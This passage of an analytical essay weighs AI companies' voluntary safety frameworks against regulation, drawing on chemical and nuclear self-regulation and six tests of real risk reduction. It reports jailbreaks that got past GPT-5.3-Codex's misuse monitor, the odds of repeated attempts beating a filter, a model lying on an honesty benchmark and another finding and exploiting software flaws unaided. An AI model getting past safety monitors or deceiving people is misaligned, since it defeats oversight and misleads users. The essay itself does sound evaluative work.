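Later versions have not restored the promise. Version 3.1, in April 2026, made explicit that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the newest on December 2.

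There is some evidence that softer goals can work. In February, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for getting past its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic both chose the goal and judged the result.

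Anthropic has since chosen to hold back without having promised to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a six-week delay to training. This counts against the view that dropping the promise meant Anthropic would never stop. But nobody could have relied on these steps in advance, and nobody can rely on Anthropic to repeat them.

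### When reassurance replaces regulation

Frameworks can also make binding rules less likely. If voters believe that companies have the danger under control, they have less reason to demand a law, and legislators can turn to other problems. Companies that oppose a bill can point to their frameworks as proof that it isn't needed.

Supporters of frameworks saw this danger early. Christiano wrote in 2023 that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, and that he would have significant reservations about them if he thought they made regulation harder. He also worried that the name "responsible scaling" might give people a false sense of security. Karnofsky argued the same year that the danger was fairly small, because legislators would treat the companies' policies as a minimum if the public wanted strict rules, and if the public didn't, the policies might be the best protection available.

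Critics responded that political will isn't fixed. A government under pressure to act on AI may have only a short time to pass a strong law. If companies offer it a modest framework during that time, ministers can announce that they have dealt with the problem and move on. On this view, frameworks use up the demand for regulation, whereas Karnofsky's argument assumes they barely affect it.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much a framework's benefit depends on how others respond. Suppose a strong law would cut the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, and such a law has a 30% chance of passing if there is no framework. The framework would cut the chance of disaster to 0.9% if no law passes, and would add nothing if one does.

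| | Chance of a strong law | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | 30% | 0.85% |
| Framework makes the law more likely | 40% | 0.74% |
| Framework has no effect on the law | 30% | 0.78% |
| Framework makes the law less likely | 20% | 0.82% |
| Framework makes the law much less likely | 10% | 0.86% |

The framework does some good even if it lowers the chance of a law to 20%, and does more harm than good only if that chance falls below 12.5%. A weaker framework that cut the chance of disaster only to 0.98% would do more harm than good if the chance of a law fell below about 27%.

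The analyst should record these changes only once, as risk reduction or, in the last row, as added risk.

### Three laws as evidence

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice are the best evidence that frameworks lead to regulation. Williams and Freund think frameworks served as a foundation for all three. SB 53 turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty within about two years of the first framework, and its drafters could see that companies were already doing much of what the bill would require.

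Frameworks probably had less influence in Europe. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and negotiators agreed on duties for general-purpose models in December 2023, three months after the first framework appeared. The EU would almost certainly have regulated these models anyway. Frameworks more likely influenced the details of the 2025 Code.

The American laws also stop roughly where voluntary practice stopped, so they can force careless companies to catch up but require little more of careful ones. SB 53 requires neither an outside audit nor any particular standard of safety, and it did not prevent Anthropic from rewriting its RSP seven weeks after the law took effect. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, which leaves it free to change the RSP.

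Supporters of the rival explanation can point to SB 1047, the stronger California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Several companies had frameworks by then, and the law that followed was much closer to those frameworks. But Newsom gave other reasons for the veto. One was the danger of reassurance. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models.

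Companies have also asked for credit for steps they have already taken. In August 2025, OpenAI proposed that California treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This could have reduced duplication, but it would have let a voluntary agreement substitute for state law.

A year later, OpenAI argued in the other direction in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which presents the White House commitments as building blocks for national rules. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, explains that the proposal would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. That would be a good example of promises leading to regulation. But if the federal law also prevented states from going further, its modest minimum requirements could become the strictest allowed.

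Events in Washington during 2026 look more like substitution. In May the White House was considering a working group to oversee the testing of powerful models before release. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, took this as an admission "that Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin 2026, *White House working group on AI*). By August, a White House meeting with the leading companies had produced another voluntary framework, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

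On September 29, after a series of serious safety failures, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says it makes self-regulation Washington's official response to the failures. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start".

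The accord may have relieved pressure for a law, but the administration might not have supported a strong one anyway. The accord mentions possible future laws, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. If the accord leads to regulation, its audits will probably appear in a bill that gives someone the power to enforce them. If it replaces regulation, opponents of such a bill will probably cite the accord as a reason to reject it.

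### What happened in the chemical industry

Older industries have longer records. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme intended partly to restore public confidence. Members had to follow codes on topics such as pollution prevention and plant safety, but for more than a decade the programme didn't require anyone outside the industry to certify that they did.

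In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used emissions that more than 3,000 plants had reported to the US government, adjusting for differences such as size and type of business. Companies with worse pollution records were more likely to join, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can enjoy the shared reputation without doing the work.

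This comparison does not show whether joining caused the slower progress, since the companies that joined may have had harder problems to fix. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, and weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Over the same period, pollution at all the plants fell by about 4% a year.

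The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which estimated that membership cut the chance of an accident by about 69%. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes the news, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If AI companies respond in the same way, voluntary frameworks should do more to prevent embarrassing incidents than to reduce dangers that fall mainly on other people.

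Congress kept regulating the chemical industry despite the reassurance that Responsible Care offered. It had passed a law in 1986 that required plants to report their toxic emissions, and it tightened the rules on air pollution and chemical accidents after the programme began. The programme may have made those later rules weaker than they would otherwise have been. The reporting law also gave researchers the data they needed to discover that the programme was not reducing pollution.

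### What happened in the nuclear industry

The nuclear industry's response to Three Mile Island was more forceful. In 1979, within months of the accident, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It set standards and sent teams of experienced engineers to inspect every plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO worked. The title refers to the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could end nuclear power for every company.

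INPO graded the plants and shared the grades at private meetings of the companies' chief executives, where a poor grade was humiliating. It could also count on insurers, who cared about its findings, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could shut a reactor down. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board for change, and the top executives left.

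Rees credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with a large part of the improvement in nuclear safety during the 1980s, when emergency shutdowns became much less common. His evidence comes mainly from interviews and documents. Every company with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so he had no non-members to compare them with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident, and some of the improvement must be due to that.

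| | Responsible Care, up to 2001 | INPO | AI safety frameworks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Mostly the companies themselves | Teams of inspectors from INPO | Mostly the companies themselves, with some outside reviews |
| What happens to poor performers | Little in practice | Pressure from other companies and insurers | Bad publicity, and fines under some laws |
| Government power behind it | Separate laws on pollution and accidents | A regulator that can close a plant | The EU can restrict a model; California can fine a company that breaks its own framework |

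AI frameworks resemble Responsible Care more than INPO, although the recent laws and outside reviews have brought them closer to INPO. AI companies might also find INPO's methods hard to copy. American electricity companies in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they could show each other their weaknesses without losing customers. But AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and an inspector who learns about a company's safety may also learn how to build a better model.

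AI companies may also feel less dependent on each other's safety. After the security incidents of summer 2026, the companies involved kept operating and Anthropic raised a record sum from investors. An AI company that expects a rival's accident to bring it new customers has less reason to help that rival avoid one.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) kept its grades of nuclear plants from the public, so the grades could do little to reassure people who lived near a reactor. The secrecy made it easier for inspectors to be blunt, and the people who saw the grades could act on them. Inspectors for an AI industry body could similarly report serious weaknesses privately to other companies and to a regulator that can stop a release. The public would see less of what inspectors found and would have to trust the regulator to act on it.

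## How to tell risk reduction from the appearance of it

The nuclear industry's inspectors could visit a plant and examine it. Most people who judge an AI safety measure see only what the company publishes about it, so they need a way to tell whether the measure prevents harm or mainly shows that someone is trying to.

A measure can fail to prevent harm without anyone being dishonest. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish two things that organisations often confuse. *Safety work* is activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as audits and training sessions. The *safety of work* is the prevention of injury. Rae and Provan argue that safety work is mainly a performance and is only partly meant to prevent injuries. An organisation also has to convince other people that it is doing enough, or it couldn't carry on its business. Because safety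 is extremely hard to measure, organisations end up relying on evidence that the safety work took place instead of evidence that anyone is safer.

Suppose a factory has a serious accident once every ten years on average, and a new procedure might halve that rate. The chance of five years without an accident is 61% at the old rate and 78% at the new one. A manager who starts out 50% confident that the procedure works should be only 56% confident after five accident-free years. But within a month, the manager can truthfully report that every worker has completed the training.

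*An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on paperwork, demonstrating safety to others and promoting it among colleagues. They found it harder to change the physical conditions of the job, and often couldn't say what a task was meant to achieve. Regulators can do the same. Comcare's *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety*, a session on workplace regulation in Australia, asked what evidence there is that regulating management systems protects front-line workers. California's SB 53 relies on a similar assumption when it requires AI companies to write and follow frameworks.

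AI catastrophes would be much rarer than factory accidents, so an AI company has even less evidence about whether its safeguards work. An outsider can still learn a lot by asking six questions about a measure, although each leads to the wrong conclusion in some cases.

### Which path to harm does it block, and by how much?

A measure reduces risk only if it makes some route to harm less likely or less damaging. Someone defending it should be able to name the route, estimate its share of the expected harm, and say how often the measure would stop it. If 30% of the expected harm from a model comes from hackers using it to attack networks, and a filter stops half of those attacks, the filter removes 15% of the total.

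OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports test results for a filter of this kind. GPT-5.3-Codex is a coding model, released in February 2026, with an automated monitor that looks for dangerous hacking content. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 78% of dangerous requests and 89% of dangerous replies. Only 37% of the requests it flagged were dangerous, so most of those flags were false alarms.

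Testers then spent 1,375 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that gets past the monitor on a whole set of forbidden requests, and found six. The UK government's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. Within 200 attempts, that jailbreak produced a forbidden answer to 78% of the test requests.

A filter's success rate on single requests can make it sound stronger than it is, because people can try repeatedly. If a filter stops 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also relies on other safeguards, including suspending accounts that its monitor flags, which may stop many people before their twentieth try.

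Some useful measures don't block any particular path to harm. If a rule protects employees who report dangers, they might reveal a falsified test, a stolen model or a fault nobody had imagined, but an analyst who insisted on a single path would give the rule no credit. Analysts can also undervalue backup safeguards. If a door has two locks and either would stop a thief, removing one changes nothing, so each lock looks useless when the analyst considers it separately.

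### What result would have stopped or changed a release?

A test has no value as evidence if no result could change a decision. A company can show that results matter by writing down in advance what it will do in response to them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" threshold for dangerous abilities needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a higher standard.

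In August 2026, a test result did change OpenAI's actions. After several days of tests on an unreleased model called Astra, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter new security controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing well on tasks, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

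These pauses were narrower than the halt the framework prescribes. OpenAI could answer that announcing the new controls specified the necessary safeguards, so the framework no longer required a halt. But the company was rewriting the framework at the time, which makes it harder to predict what result would stop its next model.

Earlier in the year, OpenAI decided that the six jailbreaks its testers had found should not block the release of GPT-5.3-Codex and promised to fix them. That may have been reasonable given its other safeguards, but an outsider would want to know whether sixty would have blocked the release.

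A test that has never stopped a release may still be useful, because engineers who know that a strict test is coming may fix faults beforehand. Asking only whether a measure has stopped a release can also miss important safeguards, such as watching a model in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that in July 2026 the company paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that its pre-release tests had missed.

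### Would the company keep it if no outsider could see it?

A company often has reason to keep an effective safeguard even if nobody outside knows about it, because an accident would hurt the company too, but this reason doesn't apply to a measure whose only use is to impress people. Nobody can directly observe what a company would do in secret, but some evidence is nearly direct. For example, the measure may cover models that only employees use, or the company may have adopted it long before telling anyone.

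When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it had been monitoring its own staff's use of such models for five months. It admitted that this monitoring, which reviews actions only after they happen, could not prevent harm. Anthropic's failure to apply its biological filters to contractors is a less favourable example because outsiders could not have noticed it. That failure may, however, have been a mistake rather than a choice.

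Disclosure can reduce risk, but it fails this test because it works only when people see it. No company would publish incident reports that nobody could read, yet published reports can help other companies fix the same fault and regulators notice a pattern. A public promise also depends on an audience. For these measures, it is more useful to ask who will receive the information and what they can do with it. It is also a good sign if a company publishes facts that make it look bad.

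### Does it improve safety more than a better model would anyway?

More capable AI models usually make fewer mistakes, so they score better on any safety test that rewards accuracy. This allows *safetywashing*, in which a company presents ordinary progress as safety progress. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) investigated how many safety *benchmarks*, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare models, make this possible.

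They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and converted the scores to a common scale. They then combined each model's results into a single number:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ to z₁₂ are the model's scores on the 12 tests and w₁ to w₁₂ are the weights. Ren and colleagues chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. The resulting score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

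Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the more capable of any two models always scored as safer, and −100% means it always scored as less safe. A correlation near zero means the rankings were mostly unrelated.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
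|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally when making decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
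| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, students' mathematics scores on the two main American college entrance exams have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. A developer could raise its score on TruthfulQA by training a larger model, without working separately on honesty.

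One of their examples is *calibration*, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 90% sure of every answer and is right 90% of the time, while another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But on the Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, the more accurate model gets 0.09 and the other gets 0.24. Across chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

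These figures describe models from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues advised rechecking the correlations as training methods changed. Later evidence also suggests that greater ability doesn't improve every kind of safety. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3-Codex followed its policy on hacking slightly less often than the earlier GPT-5.2-Thinking. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks without human guidance, an ability that would make the model more dangerous if someone misused it.

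An improvement can still be valuable when the correlation is high. If a more capable medical chatbot gives fewer harmful answers, its users are safer. But the company shouldn't credit the improvement to a separate safety programme, and an analyst should also count any new dangers that the extra ability brings. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures safety, because a test that produced random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The WMDP result is true almost by definition, since the benchmark is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed.

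### Did it survive when it became costly?

Keeping a safeguard is stronger evidence that a developer thinks it works when the safeguard would delay a product or slow down research than when it is easy to keep. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%. If OpenAI keeps accepting that overhead when a rival is ahead, it will be good evidence that the company thinks the monitoring works.

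Promises to pause have done badly by this standard. Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned theirs.

Four other cases are more disputed. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has criticised OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic over how they handled their own rules. Gallagher sets out the group's side in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

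GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High hacking ability. The safeguards that OpenAI's framework lists for that level include protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. OpenAI did not apply this requirement to GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, it called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that also have *long-range autonomy*, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

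The framework gives OpenAI's reading some support, because beside the list of safeguards it describes the danger of hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But another part of the framework already proposes a misalignment report for any model that combines long-range autonomy with High ability in any tracked area, so on OpenAI's reading the hacking requirement would add little. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post published well before the dispute, also treated High hacking ability as enough to trigger the safeguards. The critics seem to have the better reading, although OpenAI may have drafted the rule badly.

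OpenAI also had weak evidence about the model. It admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. US government testers found that GPT-5.3-Codex could still produce new results on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This makes it harder to be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy, though it doesn't prove autonomy by OpenAI's definition.

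OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

According to Gallagher, Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the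 model was safe to launch.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this model, but the timing doesn't prove it. If Google carried out the further evaluations before launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate the model, even though outsiders couldn't see the results when they started using the model.

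Gallagher reports that the framework xAI published in August 2025 barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. Honesty in conversation may matter less for such a model, but this defense would be more convincing if the framework had included that exception. Gallagher says that losing control is arguably a greater danger with models that carry out tasks themselves.

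xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. The limit may have pushed the company to make its model more honest, or the company may have done just enough to pass. Results from a different honesty test could help show which.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. Nobody accuses Anthropic of breaking a rule in this case, but Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the company's voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its risk levels. Stelling and colleagues also considered the voluntary policy more comprehensive.

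Gallagher includes no reply from Anthropic on this point. The company could argue that fining developers for breaking their own frameworks encourages them to promise less, and that a separate voluntary policy lets it aim higher. But the compliance framework, rather than the more impressive voluntary policy, shows what the law can make Anthropic do.

Companies sometimes have good reasons to abandon a safeguard, such as finding that it doesn't work or replacing it with a better one. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell a justified change from a weakening of standards unless companies publish their changes and reasons. Looking only for broken promises also favours companies that promise very little. xAI is open to criticism over MASK partly because it published a number that others could check.

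### Has someone independent checked it?

An independent check is most useful when the checkers can choose what to examine, see the system itself and publish bad results. Their skill also matters. The AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to develop its jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex's monitor, while the testers in OpenAI's campaign found one for roughly every 230 hours of work. The comparison is rough because the two groups worked under different conditions. But OpenAI also noticed that its more skilled testers succeeded faster, so hours spent testing are a poor guide to the quality of the testing.

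In November 2026 OpenAI announced a closer form of outside checking. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, which all affect how far outsiders can rely on the results.

Even a fully independent auditor can give false reassurance by checking a company against a weak standard. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the framework is easy to follow.

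### What the scorecards measure

Several outside groups have graded AI companies on safety. Stelling and colleagues graded the companies' frameworks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that companies had kept promises made from 2023 onwards. The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade companies on a wider range of evidence, including safety benchmarks, news reports and answers to a survey.

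| Study | Design | Range of scores | Weakest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frameworks, 65 weighted criteria | 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic); median 18% | Analysing risks and setting limits on them |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies, 30 yes-or-no indicators, evidence up to December 2024 | 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI); mean 53% | Protecting models against theft; mean 17% |
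| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies, 37 indicators, evidence up to June 2026 | F (Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI) to C+ (Anthropic) | Preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities; best grade D+ |

(Wang and colleagues also give the average for protecting models as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores they report for individual companies.)

The percentages measure different things. Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that no company yet meets. Even a company that matched the best of its competitors on every criterion would score only 54%.

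All three studies depend heavily on what companies write or disclose, so they can reward the appearance of safety. Stelling and colleagues gave credit for describing a process, whether or not it was good. A company could set its danger thresholds too high to catch anything and still score well. It could also ignore its framework. xAI, for example, promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting them.

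Different evidence can produce a very different ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third in their study.

In the White House study, companies scored best on labelling AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%. But only eight of the sixteen companies made models that produced such content, and many of the others got full marks because they had nothing to label. The low score for protecting models may understate how secure they are, since a company with excellent security has good reason not to publish the details. The Future of Life Institute left out spending on this kind of security because companies rarely disclose it, and acknowledges that it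 can't independently verify what companies say.

Grading documents is still useful, because outsiders can't hold a company to a promise it never made or made too vaguely to check. A low score is good evidence that a company has given outsiders little to enforce, but weaker evidence that its models are dangerous. A high score doesn't establish that the models are safe.

### Five measures compared

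The table gives a rough judgement of how typical versions of five measures do on the six questions. An analyst shouldn't just count the favourable answers, because some questions matter more for certain measures. Incident reporting needs particular care because a company that reports ten incidents may be less safe than one that reports two, or it may be looking harder.

| Question | Outside testing before release | Published framework | Misuse filters | Safety pledge | Incident reporting |
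|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which path to harm does it block? | Release of a model with faults that testers can find | None directly; it should trigger other safeguards | Users seeking help with weapons or hacking | None directly | Repeats of a known failure |
| What result would stop or change a release? | A serious fault, if the company has agreed to act on it | Crossing a threshold, if the rule is firm | Too many successful jailbreaks, if the company has set a limit | Usually none | A serious incident, or several similar ones |
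| Would the company keep it unseen? | Perhaps, to find faults before users do | It might keep the rules but not publish them | Probably, if misuse would hurt the company | No | No, but it works by being seen |
| Does it add to what better models bring? | Yes, if the company fixes what testers find | Yes, if it leads to extra safeguards | Yes; Ren and colleagues found that capability alone didn't stop jailbreaks | Only if it changes what the company does | Yes, if companies act on the reports |
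| Does it survive when costly? | Uncertain; a company in a hurry may give testers less time | Mixed; several companies have weakened promises to pause | Mixed; Anthropic still requires its filters but left a gap for contractors | Often not, unless breaking it carries a penalty | More likely if the law requires it |
| Can someone independent check it? | Yes, if testers have enough access and can publish | The text is easy to check, but the practice is not | Yes, by trying to get past them | Only if the promise is specific | Partly; unreported incidents are hard to find |
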